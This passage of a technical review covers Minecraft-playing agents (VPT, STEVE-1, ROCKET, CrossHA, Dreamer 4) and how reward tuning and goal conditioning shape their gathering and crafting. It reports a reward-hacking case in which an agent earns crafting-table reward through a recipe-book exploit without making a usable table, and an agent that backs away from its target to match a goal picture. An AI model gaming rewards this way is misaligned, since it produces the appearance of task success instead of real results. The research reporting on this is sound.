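### Training from scratch and without the penalty

Baker and colleagues compared four ways of training an agent with these rewards. Each row of the table describes a single training run, so small differences would mean little, but the differences here are large.

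| Starting policy | KL penalty | Furthest progress | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Occasional sticks, no reliable log collection | Almost none |
| Foundation model | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces | About 13 |
| Early-game model | No | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables | At most 4 |
| Early-game model | Yes | Diamond pickaxes | About 25 |

The agent that started from a random policy learned to get a few sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. Human play therefore provided a skill that the agent could not learn from rewards alone in this amount of practice.

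Without the penalty, the trained agent could obtain only the four items the early-game model already could. Baker and colleagues think it lost its other skills while improving at these. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because this run also used a learning rate about a seventh of the usual one, the best of five the researchers tried. At the usual rate, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs, although the early-game model could chop trees before reinforcement learning began. The penalty seems to have protected the gathering skill as well as later skills.

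*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with starting from the foundation model. In this version of the game, a player can click on an item in the recipe book and close the inventory before the crafting grid fills. The item then appears in the inventory without using any materials, but the player can't use it. The agent learned to earn the reward for crafting tables this way, while an agent that started from the early-game model did not, perhaps because it had a stronger tendency to make real tables.

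Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, but their accounts differ. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent trained from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe, while the 2022 results show it mining iron ore. Its reward of about 13 is hard to explain without a working pickaxe, since all the wooden and stone items together are worth only 8. The two papers may be describing different runs. The trick shows a weakness of rewarding each intermediate step separately, since an agent can learn to obtain a crafting table that is useless for crafting.

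### Tests of the reward-tuned model

OpenAI released the weights of its models, so other researchers could test them. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) put the reward-tuned model in unusual situations and examined the network's internal activity. They ask readers to treat the behavioural experiments as anecdotes, like stories about surprising animals, not as proof of a mechanism. Some of the experiments provide much stronger evidence than others.

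In normal play, the agent walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs and starts crafting. Jucys and colleagues describe this behaviour as very consistent, but that does little to explain why the agent stops at four. By the recipes given earlier, four logs make 16 planks, and a crafting table with wooden and stone pickaxes uses nine of them. The agent has enough wood to move on, but it misses some reward because it earns points for each log up to the eighth.

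The rewards could produce this apparent sensitivity to need without the agent having any grasp of what the wood is for. Another log takes at least 60 steps, and at the discount rate used in training, a delay of that length reduces the value of all later rewards by about 6%. Once the rewards ahead have a discounted value above roughly 2, the delay reduces their value by more than the log adds. The planks, sticks, table and first pickaxe that come next are worth up to 4 before discounting, so an agent that maximised its reward might well stop early.

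#### Logs at the start

Giving the agent wood in advance tests more directly whether it chops trees out of need. Jucys and colleagues started it with enough logs for a crafting table, to find out what makes it begin crafting. On the first attempt, it ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to chop trees. The researchers had not recorded this attempt, and they needed more than 500 episodes to reproduce the behavior. In most of the other episodes, the agent crafted with the logs and continued towards the pickaxe.

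The 500 ordinary episodes deserve much more weight than the two strange ones. They show that the agent usually skips its opening routine if it already has wood, so it isn't just replaying a fixed sequence that begins with a tree. Dropping the logs is a rare mistake. At a rate of one in 500, the researchers had only a 0.2% chance of seeing it on the first attempt, so either they were very lucky or something about that attempt was different.

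The test that Jucys and colleagues ran is still narrow, because an agent could pass it after learning only to open the crafting menu when it sees logs in its inventory. Such an agent could fail if it started with logs or crafted items. An agent that works out how much wood it needs would chop two more logs if it started with two, and none if it started with a table and both pickaxes.

#### A tree or a diamond

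In another experiment, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. The ore was worth about 20 times as much as a log. The agent went for the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

Two runs are too few to establish a preference. With one result of each kind, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's chance of choosing the tree runs from about 1% to 99%. Choosing the tree also sacrifices less than it seems to, because the agent can mine the diamond afterwards. The first run does show that the agent can still start with a tree when it holds an iron pickaxe, which should make the early wooden tools unnecessary.

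#### A villager under leaves

In the best-known experiment, Jucys and colleagues replaced a tree trunk with a villager, a human character in the game, dressed in brown. They put leaves and logs above the villager and fenced it in with invisible blocks. The agent usually approached and punched the villager, and in roughly 30% of episodes killed it, which takes about 20 punches.

This happened far too often to be chance, but it required an artificial scene, because villagers who were free to move ran away and the agent stopped pursuing them. When the researchers placed two villagers in the artificial scene at equal distances from the agent, it went to the left one in about half of roughly 100 runs and to the right one in most of the rest. In a few runs, it headed for real trees further away instead.

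The experiment is good evidence about what the agent recognises as a tree, but weaker evidence about why it attacks trees, since an agent that needed wood and mistook a villager for a trunk would do the same. Repeating the experiment with an agent that already had plenty of logs would be a better test of why it attacks. If it attacked just as often, its need for wood would have little to do with the attacks.

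### A response to the inventory or to the tree

These results could mean that the policy gathers wood when its inventory lacks it, or that it does so in response to seeing a tree. The episodes that started with logs support the first reading, as does the agent's ability to continue its task when items are in unfamiliar inventory slots, including slots visible only with the menu open. The agent has a memory of just 6.4 seconds for a task that takes several minutes, so it must get most of its information about its progress from what is on the screen or was there very recently.

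Other results fit the second reading better. When the agent faces a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. After Jucys and colleagues removed the agent's memory, leaving it only the current frame, it could still reach a tree and slowly chop one log but couldn't craft anything. In one run with the villager, the agent attacked and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping, even though the inventory was empty. That looks like the next step of a routine, but it happened in only one run.

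The researchers also changed the network's internal activity. They recorded one layer's activity when the agent was in front of a tree, subtracted that layer's activity in an empty field, and added three times the difference while the agent played. The agent kept punching the air, even with no trees around. When they subtracted this amount instead, the agent failed to punch a tree directly in front of it. This is the most direct evidence that something related to seeing a tree drives the attack. The intervention is crude, though, because adding the difference also left the agent unable to complete tasks it could do before.

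The two readings may each be right about part of the behaviour. The inventory could affect whether the agent looks for a tree, and the sight of a trunk could trigger the attack once it arrives. This combination fits the evidence better than either reading alone. The agent would then be partly sensitive to its need for wood without having to represent the pickaxe that the wood is for. Players without wood usually look for trees, and players with wood usually open a crafting menu, so imitation could teach both habits.

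Researchers could help distinguish between these interpretations by keeping the view of the tree the same and comparing the probability of attacking when the agent holds no logs, two logs, eight logs or a finished set of tools. They wouldn't need to run whole episodes, which take about 15 minutes of processor time each and vary by chance. All these results also come from one trained network. Jucys and colleagues compare this to a biology lab with a single rat, and they expect that retraining VPT from a different random start could change how it treats villagers.

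#### Similar tests in simpler games

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) made this kind of change in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. Their agent learned by reinforcement learning alone, without human recordings. It received 1 point the first time it did each of 22 things, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, and small rewards for changes in health. The researchers edited the agent's inventory or surroundings and recorded how its estimate of future reward changed.

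Giving the agent more items usually lowered the estimate. When Naderi and colleagues swapped inventories between early and late moments in the game, the late inventory lowered the estimate at both moments in 89.1% of cases. The network appears to use the inventory to infer how many first-time rewards are left. It also distinguishes useful materials from useless ones. In 95.61% of the situations tested, it assigned the highest value to having both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, rather than just one or neither.

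Such a network has learned something about what is needed to reach a goal, without copying people. But the tests measure its reward predictions, which are separate from the policy that chooses its actions, so they don't show whether the agent would walk past a tree if it had enough wood. Making the same edits to VPT's inventory and measuring its action probabilities would address the question more directly.

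Another method is to look for plans inside the network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from an agent's internal state which squares of a grid it would soon visit. The predicted squares tended to form connected paths, as a plan would. If a probe could predict from VPT's internal activity during chopping which item VPT would make next, that would be evidence that it wasn't purely responding to trees. A probe could still pick up information that the network holds but doesn't use, so researchers would also need to alter that information and see whether the behaviour changed.

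Counting surplus items is simpler, but what a surplus indicates depends on what the agent's training rewarded. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used this method in a keys-and-chests game like the one described earlier. Some test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably giving too much priority to collecting them. Training never rewarded collecting keys in itself. For VPT, carrying up to eight logs would not indicate a separate drive to collect, because each of those logs earned a reward.

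### Copied from players, then rewarded

VPT's foundation model learned to chop trees from videos of human players, before it received any reward. Reinforcement learning then rewarded logs separately, so chopping would have earned reward even if wood had been useless for making a pickaxe. VPT therefore does not show that rewarding only the finished item can create a gathering habit in an agent that starts without one. The knowledge that a diamond pickaxe requires wood came from the players in the videos and the researchers who wrote the list of rewards.

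If the agent still chopped trees after logs were taken off that list, the habit might have survived because it led to later rewards or because the KL penalty preserved it. If the penalty were removed too and the agent chopped more reliably than the early-game model, that would suggest that later rewards had strengthened a habit learned from players.

The run that started from a random policy comes closest to testing whether reward can create the habit, and it failed even though each log earned a reward. The failure was mostly one of exploration, like that of Plan4MC's agents when they started far from a tree, but here the main obstacle was the controls. The result is therefore weak evidence about games with easier controls. The Crafter agent, for instance, learned without human play. Among the wood it collected, only the first piece earned a reward, so more wood was useful only for what it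 helped the agent make or do. Even there, the designers rewarded that first piece and every tool made from wood as separate achievements.

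## STEVE-1: gathering with and without an instruction to gather

VPT chops trees well, but it has no goal input, so nobody can instruct it to. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) added a goal input for about $60 of computing, producing an agent that follows short instructions such as "get dirt". Researchers can therefore compare runs that name only the final goal with runs that also include an instruction to gather. STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when given only the final goal, but it succeeded at least half the time when it was also instructed to gather.

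### Goals from later in the recording

Recordings of play rarely come with labels for what the player was trying to do, and paying people to add them is expensive. STEVE-1 avoids most of this work through hindsight relabelling, which treats a later moment of a recording as the goal of the actions before it. If a player breaks a log at step 150, the steps before it become an example of how to break a log, whatever the player intended.

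The training program jumps ahead in a recording by a random number of steps, between 15 and 200, and uses the moment where it lands as the goal for every step in between. It then jumps again from there, so the goal changes several times within one stretch of play. At 20 steps per second, no goal is more than ten seconds away. All jump lengths are equally likely, so the average step has its goal 67 steps ahead, or a little over three seconds. A quarter of steps have a goal more than five seconds away.

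MineCLIP, the video model that supplied MineDojo's rewards, converts the 16 frames that end at the chosen moment into a vector $z$. Sixteen frames are less than a second of play. The policy is VPT's network with one addition, which combines this vector with the network's description $x_t$ of each frame:

$$x_t \rightarrow x_t + Wz + b$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are learned along with the rest of the network. Training is behavioural cloning, as it was for VPT, with the goals as extra inputs and no reward for reaching them.

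The recordings contain 54 million frames. About 39 million come from contractors who were building houses or working towards a diamond pickaxe, and VPT agents produced the rest. To get examples of an agent changing its task, the researchers switched at random between two VPT agents during an episode and sometimes turned the agent to face another way.

A user can give the agent a goal by showing it a short clip. For written instructions, a second model generates a clip vector that suits the sentence. This model trained on 2,000 hand-labelled clips and about 50,000 pairs of sentences and clips that MineCLIP matched automatically. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from its training data, the agent could still dig holes and collect dirt on request. This is evidence only about language, because MineCLIP already associated those words with digging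 and the policy had still trained on clips of digging.

### Classifier-free guidance

The policy often ignored the goal it was given and followed its default behaviour. OpenAI's researchers had the same problem when they gave VPT written instructions. Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with it using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates the effect of the goal.

During training, they removed the goal from a tenth of the examples, so the network learned to act both with a goal and without one. During play, the network calculates its logits both ways. Logits are the scores that a network converts into action probabilities. The agent then acts on a combination of the two:

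$$\text{logits} = (1+\lambda)\,f(o,z) - \lambda\,f(o)$$

Here $f(o,z)$ is the logits with the goal, $f(o)$ is the logits without it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $\lambda$ is zero, the agent uses only the logits with the goal.

Suppose the agent can either attack a tree or dig for dirt. Without a goal, it attacks the tree with probability 0.9. With the goal of getting dirt, it still attacks the tree with probability 0.8, so the goal has only raised its chance of digging from 0.1 to 0.2. The gap between the logits for digging and attacking is the logarithm of the odds, which is $\ln(0.2/0.8)\approx-1.39$ with the goal and $\ln(0.1/0.9)\approx-2.20$ without it. With $\lambda=6$, the gap becomes

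$$7\times(-1.39) - 6\times(-2.20) \approx 3.5$$

and the probability of digging rises to about 0.97. Guidance has turned a weak preference into a near certainty. It has also nearly eliminated tree-chopping, which was the agent's default, because the goal made chopping slightly less likely.

The best values of $\lambda$ in the experiments were between 5 and 7. With guidance, the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did with the same goals and $\lambda=0$.

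### Collecting one material on request

In the main tests, each episode lasted two and a half minutes. With the relevant written instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times more dirt, 4.9 times more wood and 22 times more seeds than a VPT agent with no goal. It also travelled 4.3 times farther. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as OpenAI's own text-conditioned version of VPT, even though that agent had twice as much time.

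The multiples depend as much on VPT's default behavior as on STEVE-1's skill. VPT already collects wood without being instructed to, which left less room for improvement, but it hardly ever collects dirt. If the figure of 75 comes from the most detailed dirt prompt, which yielded 26.7 blocks, then VPT averaged about a third of a block per episode.

If guidance increases the amount of wood STEVE-1 collects by a factor of 15, and the guided agent collects only 4.9 times as much as VPT, then STEVE-1 without guidance, when told to collect wood, collects about a third as much as VPT does with no instruction. This fraction is rough because the two comparisons may have used different prompts, but it suggests that fine-tuning alone weakened VPT's tendency to chop trees.

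Lifshitz and colleagues measured how much dirt the agent collected under five written instructions.

| Instruction | Dirt collected | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| A longer prompt that makes the request in five ways, one of them "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

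The last two instructions are for the same material, but the agent collected almost three times as much with the longer one. Some of the increase may be because the longer instruction specifies "a ton of dirt". But similar rewording also improved wood and seed collection, which suggests that repeating a request in different words gives the policy a clearer goal vector.

An appendix extends the comparison to eleven goals, with ten episodes each, and reports the logs, dirt and seeds collected under every goal. The agent collected much more of an item when its goal was to collect that item. Under unrelated goals, it tended to collect less than VPT does with no goal. For example, it collected fewer logs than VPT when trying to break a flower. The researchers also watched videos of the agent and judged which of the eleven tasks it had completed. The matching goal gave the best result for eight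 of the tasks. The exceptions involved similar activities, such as breaking leaves and breaking wood, or swimming and going underwater.

STEVE-1's gathering therefore depends strongly on its instruction, whereas a policy that merely imitated players might head for the trees whatever its goal. This also means that STEVE-1 won't gather unless a goal prompts it to.

### Asking only for a tower or for planks

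Lifshitz and colleagues tested this with two tasks that require materials. Building a tower takes blocks, and making wooden planks takes a log. In one condition, the agent received only the final goal. In the other, the researchers used prompt chaining, which means giving the agent a sequence of goals. For the first 1,500 steps, the goal was to get dirt for the tower or break wood for the planks. For the next 1,500, it was to build the tower or make the planks. All the goals were given as clips, so the model that interprets text wasn't used.

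| Task | Final goal alone | Gathering goal first |
|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | Almost never | 50% |
| Make wooden planks | Almost never | 70% |

With chaining, the agent started digging at once and kept digging until the goal changed. Its height then rose quickly as its stock of dirt fell. In the planks task, it collected many logs and began converting them as soon as the goal switched. It could do both halves of each task and carry the materials from one half to the other. Without an instruction to gather, it almost never started collecting the blocks needed for a tower or the logs needed for planks.

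Making planks is about the easiest test of unprompted gathering in Minecraft, because it takes only one log and no crafting table. The list of abilities in the paper's appendix shows the same dependence on supplied materials. STEVE-1 can build a tower if it has blocks ready to use, make planks if it has logs, and make a wooden pickaxe if it has the materials and is already facing a crafting table.

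The chained runs pass the reuse test in a limited way, since one policy can break wood for its own sake or as the first half of making planks. The researchers chose the order of the goals and decided when gathering should stop by switching goals after a fixed number of steps. The agent collected more logs than a few planks require because it was following the first goal, so the extra logs aren't evidence of hoarding and can't show whether the agent would stop by itself when it had enough.

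### Why the final goal did not lead to gathering

Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that their goals were too close in time to the actions paired with them. If a player digs for a minute and then builds a tower, hindsight relabelling can pair only the last ten seconds of digging with a view of the tower, so most of the digging has more digging as its goal. The policy therefore sees few examples of a player digging in order to build.

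This explains the tower result better than the planks result. A player can finish breaking a log, open the inventory and make planks within ten seconds, so some of the training examples probably showed chopping with planks as the goal. Yet the agent almost never made planks when given only the final goal.

Choosing more distant goals is an imperfect remedy because the agent got worse at simple collecting tasks as the maximum distance rose from 200 steps to 300 and then 400. A distant goal gives less information about what to do next, a difficulty that Zhou and colleagues analysed mathematically. Lifshitz and colleagues think longer distances might still help with multi-step tasks while making the agent worse at short ones.

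The content of the goal clips probably matters too. A tower clip shows less than a second of someone placing blocks and doesn't show where the blocks came from. The policy learned which actions usually come just before a scene like the one in the clip, and it can follow a clip very closely. When a clip showed a player hitting a block but not breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers corrected this by moving automatically selected clips eight frames later, when the player was more likely to have broken the block.

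In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) found a similar problem in ROCKET-2, a Minecraft agent whose goal is a picture with the target outlined. When they gave it pictures from the world it was playing in, it succeeded 75% of the time if the picture was taken close to the target, but only 24% if it was taken from far away. In one run with a distant picture, it walked up to a diamond, then backed away and settled where its view matched the picture. Seo and Yoon conclude that ROCKET-2 acts to reproduce the goal view. They then trained an agent with pictures from other worlds, so that copying the view could not lead it to the target. This agent succeeded 89% of the time with both kinds of picture. If STEVE-1 treats its clips similarly, a tower clip would prompt it to place blocks it doesn't have.

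This kind of training largely explains why the policy hasn't learned to link planks with logs. Hindsight relabelling uses only goals that the player was about to reach, so nearly every example of making planks starts with a log in the inventory or a tree close by. The policy is therefore rarely trained to pursue a goal when the materials are missing. Behavioural cloning also doesn't penalise it for failing to reach the goal, whereas an agent rewarded only for planks would get no reward until it found wood.

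STEVE-1 started from the weights of VPT, which goes from logs to planks without any instruction. But VPT's routine depends on what is on the screen, so it gives the network no way to work back from a picture of planks to the need for a tree. When STEVE-1 can't achieve a goal directly, it tends to do something that looks similar. For example, given a clip of someone punching a cow, it may punch the nearest animal. This can be useful when there are no cows around, but it wouldn't lead an agent from planks to trees, because chopping looks nothing like using a crafting menu.

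Guidance may make the problem worse. In the numerical example, it almost eliminated an action that the goal had made only slightly less likely. If a planks clip makes chopping slightly less likely than usual, guidance would suppress the habit that could have supplied the logs. The low log counts under unrelated goals are consistent with this. But the agent seems to collect little wood without guidance even when wood is its goal, so turning guidance off might not restore the habit. Running the planks task with $\lambda=0$ would be a quick test.

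### The runs that gathered logs first

There was an exception late in training, after 60 million frames. The policy sometimes gathered logs and then built a small tower, although its only goal was the tower. Lifshitz and colleagues think this is because the tower in their goal clip was made of logs.

On this account, seeing logs in the clip led the agent to gather some. That would be a simple form of unprompted gathering, since nobody told the agent to collect anything. But the agent would not have had to work out what material a tower requires, because the clip showed it.

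The timing suggests another possibility, because the agent's ability to collect logs and dirt on request was also roughly flat until 60 million frames and then improved quickly. A policy that had just become much better at chopping trees might sometimes have chopped one out of habit and responded to the tower goal only once it had logs. In that case, it would have gathered before building, but not in order to build.

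Prompting the agent with a clip of a dirt tower would help to separate these accounts. If the agent collected dirt, the material in the clip would be guiding it, but if it still collected logs, habit would be the better explanation. The paper doesn't report how often these runs occurred, and the success rate with the tower goal alone stayed low throughout training. With chaining, success rose steadily as the policy trained on more data, probably because it became more reliable at each half of the task.

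### The part that came from VPT

Fine-tuning STEVE-1 took only about 1% as much compute as training VPT, so Lifshitz and colleagues expected most of STEVE-1's abilities to come from VPT. To check, they trained four versions on 100 million frames each, three starting from different VPT models and one from random weights.

The version that started from random weights learned to collect dirt fairly well, but it could not find and chop down trees. Dirt is easier because it is usually underfoot, whereas collecting wood requires the agent to find a tree, walk to it and keep hitting the trunk. A network that could already chop learned to do so on request when trained with the same recordings and goals.

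STEVE-1 got its best results when it started from a VPT model already trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for items along the tech tree. Its shared way of getting wood therefore existed before the network had any goals, and hindsight relabelling made it available on request. The experiment doesn't show that a network develops a shared gathering skill as a result of having many goals that need one.

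### Planners that supply the missing steps

Many later systems accept this limitation and have a language model write the chain of instructions. *MineEvolve* (2026) uses STEVE-1 to carry out such instructions, as do three of the earlier agents it was compared with. In *StructAgent* (2026), GPT-4o plans, STEVE-1 acts in the world, and separate helper programs handle crafting and smelting. Starting from an empty inventory, StructAgent needs up to five sub-tasks to make a wooden item, about 11 for an iron item, and about 13 for a golden item. The planner has to supply every sub-task, including collecting the first log.

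*WISE* (2026) points out a weakness of this division of labour. An agent whose current instruction is only to collect wood may pass a cow without recognising it as an opportunity, even though a later step in its plan requires beef.

### Later goal-conditioned agents

STEVE-1's successors follow single instructions much more reliably. In *GROOT-2*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that accepts text or a reference video, and compared it with STEVE-1 on 100 Minecraft tasks. With text instructions, success rose from 6% to 37% on mining tasks and from 5% to 18% on crafting tasks. The text labels in its training data describe clips of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, around a single event such as picking up an item. These clips are shorter than STEVE-1's longest stretch between goals, so they too would rarely connect a building goal with the gathering that came before it. The benchmark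 reports success by task type and doesn't compare giving the agent only the final goal with giving it a chain of goals.

*ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) makes the intermediate steps even more explicit. The user outlines an object in a picture and chooses an interaction, such as breaking it or using it, so a user who wants planks would first have to outline a tree. In an informal test, the researchers gave the agent a picture of someone building a dirt bridge in a different world. The agent jumped and placed blocks underneath itself, then started building sideways, but it did not finish the bridge. This shows some grasp of the picture, but the agent evidently had blocks to place, so the test doesn't show what it would have done without any.

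Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JARVIS-VLA*, started instead from a model that already handled images and language, and trained it first on facts about Minecraft and then on recordings of play. The resulting model succeeded on 88% of mining tasks and 77% of crafting tasks, compared with 54% and 57% for STEVE-1. The tasks were again short, and some specified the tool, such as mining iron ore with a stone pickaxe. STEVE-1's crafting score is far higher here than in the GROOT-2 comparison, which shows how much these scores depend on the choice of tasks.

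The training on facts also raised the model's accuracy on written questions about Minecraft from 17% to 71%, including questions about which materials an item requires. The network that controls the keyboard can therefore often state a recipe, which STEVE-1 could not do. Short tasks can't show whether it would act on a recipe by going to look for the materials. An obvious test would be to start it with an empty inventory and ask it for a chest.

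Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, built an agent that writes its own intermediate step before it acts. If $A$ is that step and $a$ is the action that follows, the model learns

$$P(A,a\mid \text{instruction},\text{view}) = P(a\mid \text{instruction},\text{view},A)\,P(A\mid \text{instruction},\text{view})$$

In the paper's examples, $A$ is a small step, such as approaching a tree at a certain position on the screen, though in principle it could be as large as "get wood first". The agent breaks an instruction to chop a tree into movements, which is a different ability from working out that crafting a chest requires chopping a tree.

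Supplying every intermediate goal doesn't guarantee success either. Seo and Yoon gave several of these agents a chain of goals that went from an oak log to diamond ore to a crafting table. A controller provided the next goal as soon as the agent completed the previous one, and a program operated the crafting menus. Targets were often out of view when a stage began.

| Agent | Got the log | Also got the diamond ore |
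|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1, text goals | 16% | 2% |
| STEVE-1, video goals | 58% | 2% |
| ROCKET-2, fine-tuned | 56% | 8% |
| Attacca | 84% | 78% |

All four had trained on the same demonstrations of players searching for a target and then interacting with it. ROCKET-2 mined the ore in only four of the 28 episodes that reached this stage, although the ore came into view in 27 of them. Attacca, the agent that Seo and Yoon trained with pictures from other worlds, did much better and completed the whole chain 54% of the time. It too received the log as a separate goal, so its success is evidence that it gathers reliably when told to.

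### A final goal and nothing else

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four language-model agents only the final goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's last major opponent, and no strategy. Within 15 minutes, the agents had divided up the work of finding food, mining diamonds, making iron tools and preparing a portal. They defeated the dragon after 27 hours.

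They also solved a version of the tower problem. Crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon. Although nobody had mentioned dirt or towers, one agent worked out that the team could reach the crystals by stacking dirt and climbing.

These agents clearly gathered many different materials without being told to. They did so by writing programs for Mineflayer, a software library that already provides actions such as walking to a place or digging up a block. They relied on a general-purpose language model, which had not been built for Minecraft, to determine what the goal required. The run is therefore good evidence that an agent can work back from a distant goal to its materials, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy like STEVE-1's could learn to do so from play.

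## ROCKET-3 and Dreamer 4: reinforcement learning after human data

STEVE-1 learned only by imitation, so its training never penalised it for trying to make planks without wood. Reinforcement learning could correct this by rewarding an agent only when it completes the task. Two agents from 2025, ROCKET-3 and Dreamer 4, first learned from recordings of human play and then practised many tasks through reinforcement learning, each using a single network. Both got better at carrying out tasks, but people still decided what the agents gathered. ROCKET-3 acts on an object that someone has outlined, and Dreamer 4 follows a list of 25 sub-tasks to obtain a diamond.

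### An outlined object as the goal

In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) started from ROCKET-2's weights and kept its goal format. Each goal is a picture with an object outlined, plus an action such as breaking it. The picture comes from another viewpoint, so the agent compares it with its own view to locate the object. If a hill hides the object from the agent, something else in the picture may still serve as a landmark.

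The imitation stage used recordings in which a player approaches one object and acts on it. The object stays the same throughout a recording, so any frame that shows it can serve as the goal picture. The network learned to predict the player's actions, whether the object was in view, and where it was on the screen. After this stage, the network succeeded only when the goal picture differed very little from its starting view.

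### 100,000 generated tasks

Writing enough practice tasks by hand would have taken too long, so a program generated about 100,000 of them. It picks a random place in a random Minecraft world, chooses an action and puts suitable blocks or animals nearby. It then moves the player to a random viewpoint, takes a picture, selects a visible object and calculates where that object appears on the screen. An image model draws the object's exact outline. The program then moves the player away from the object, by about 20 blocks for an easy task and 60 for a hard one.

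The agent earns a reward if the simulator detects the required change to the chosen object, such as a block disappearing. The program fills the inventory at random but always includes whatever the action requires, such as a bow and 64 arrows for archery. This training can't reward the agent for gathering supplies in advance, because the agent always has what it needs.

The policy learns by PPO. As with VPT, a KL penalty discourages it from departing from a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, performance collapsed late in training. The frozen copy receives the goal, unlike Distral's default policy, so an agent that already behaved differently for every goal could continue to do so without being penalised. The penalty therefore protects skills from the imitation stage but does not favour shared ones.

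Average success rose from 7% to 28%. Archery success rose from under 1% to 28%, so reinforcement learning can bring out a skill that the imitation-trained policy almost never shows. Policies that skipped the imitation stage failed to learn. The agent learned faster from a mixture of easy, medium and hard distances than from hard ones alone, although only a third of the mixture was hard. In a separate test, the target was out of sight at the start and the agent had 30 seconds to reach it. ROCKET-3 succeeded 48% of the time, while most other agents succeeded only on the test's easier tasks.

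All of ROCKET-3's tasks involve going to an indicated object, and most also involve acting on it. The same behaviour works for a tree or a block of ore, so collecting wood and collecting stone are hardly separate skills. Plan4MC shared only its search between materials and used a separate policy to handle each one. In ROCKET-3, the sharing comes from the goal format, which turns every task into the same kind of problem. The agent might well be able to collect a material it had never practised on, but only if someone outlined it first.

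### Written goals

Cai and colleagues also trained STEVE-1 with the same reinforcement learning, using written goals, and its success rate stayed near zero. They conclude that language is poorly suited to these tasks because words give little help in finding an object that is far away or out of sight. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the goal format, because STEVE-1 also has a different network and went through a different imitation stage. It also succeeded so rarely that it had almost no reward to learn from.

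Other agents have since improved a great deal through reinforcement learning with written instructions. Their tasks usually accept any object of the right kind, whereas ROCKET-3's reward depends on one particular object. Language is less of a disadvantage for gathering, where any tree is usually acceptable.

*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, CrossHA, built from a model that handles images and text. At each step, CrossHA can output key presses, a named movement such as walking forward, or an object and its position on the screen. It was trained on 30 tasks, ten each in mining, crafting and combat, with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for long outputs.

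He and colleagues then tested it on more than 800 tasks. It succeeded 70.7% of the time on the mining tasks it had practised and 40.0% on unfamiliar ones. A similar agent that used only named movements reached 41.5% on the unfamiliar mining tasks, so switching between kinds of action doesn't seem to help much with gathering.

He and colleagues also examined how CrossHA chopped trees and killed sheep, in 20 episodes of each task. In both, it searched for a target, approached it and acted on it. It relied mainly on named movements to reach a tree, then pointed to the block of wood to hit. Sheep move, so it had to track their position during the approach. The shared sequence suggests a common routine for different targets, although similar outputs don't prove that the network uses the same mechanism for both.

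*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that practice on one material helps with others. Its agent trained with reinforcement learning on only eight tasks, two of which were mining diorite (a kind of stone) and mining birch logs. Success on mining tasks outside this set rose from 41.9% to 59.2%. This nearly passes the reuse test, but the agent also practised crafting and combat, so some of the gain may have come from better general control. It had also learned to collect various materials during an earlier imitation stage.

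Another result from the same paper suggests that the agent improved partly at the steps leading up to mining. When an attempt succeeds, each step receives credit

$$r_t = \gamma^{H-t}$$

where $H$ is the length of the attempt. With $\gamma=0.995$, a step taken 50 steps before success gets 78% of the full credit. With $\gamma=0.9$ it gets about 0.5%, so the walk to a distant block earns almost nothing. Training with this lower value produced an overall mining success rate of 42.0%, about the same as before reinforcement learning.

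The table compares agents on the same collection of more than 800 tasks. *3A-VLA* (2026) is an intermediate result from early 2026.

| Agent | Mining | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| 3A-VLA | 33.5% | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| CrossHA | 40.0% | 78.8% | 45.1% |
| GROW | 59.6% | 68.4% | 49.0% |

Following a single instruction in Minecraft is therefore no longer rare, though it is still unreliable. CrossHA's average is higher, but it succeeded at least once on only 45.2% of the mining tasks, compared with 67.3% for OpenHA. Wu and colleagues note that their agent mainly performs single-step tasks and has no memory, so we can infer little from these scores about whether it could work out what a larger goal requires.

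### Practice inside a world model

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They first trained a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action, on 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings made for VPT. The agent then practised inside this model and never played Minecraft itself during training.

The first part of the model compresses each frame into a list of numbers, $z_1$. During training, the program mixes this list with random noise $z_0$:

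$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1$$

$\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). A second part receives the noisy frame together with the preceding frames and actions, and learns to recover $z_1$. To generate a new frame, it starts from noise and cleans it up in four steps, which is fast enough to run in real time.

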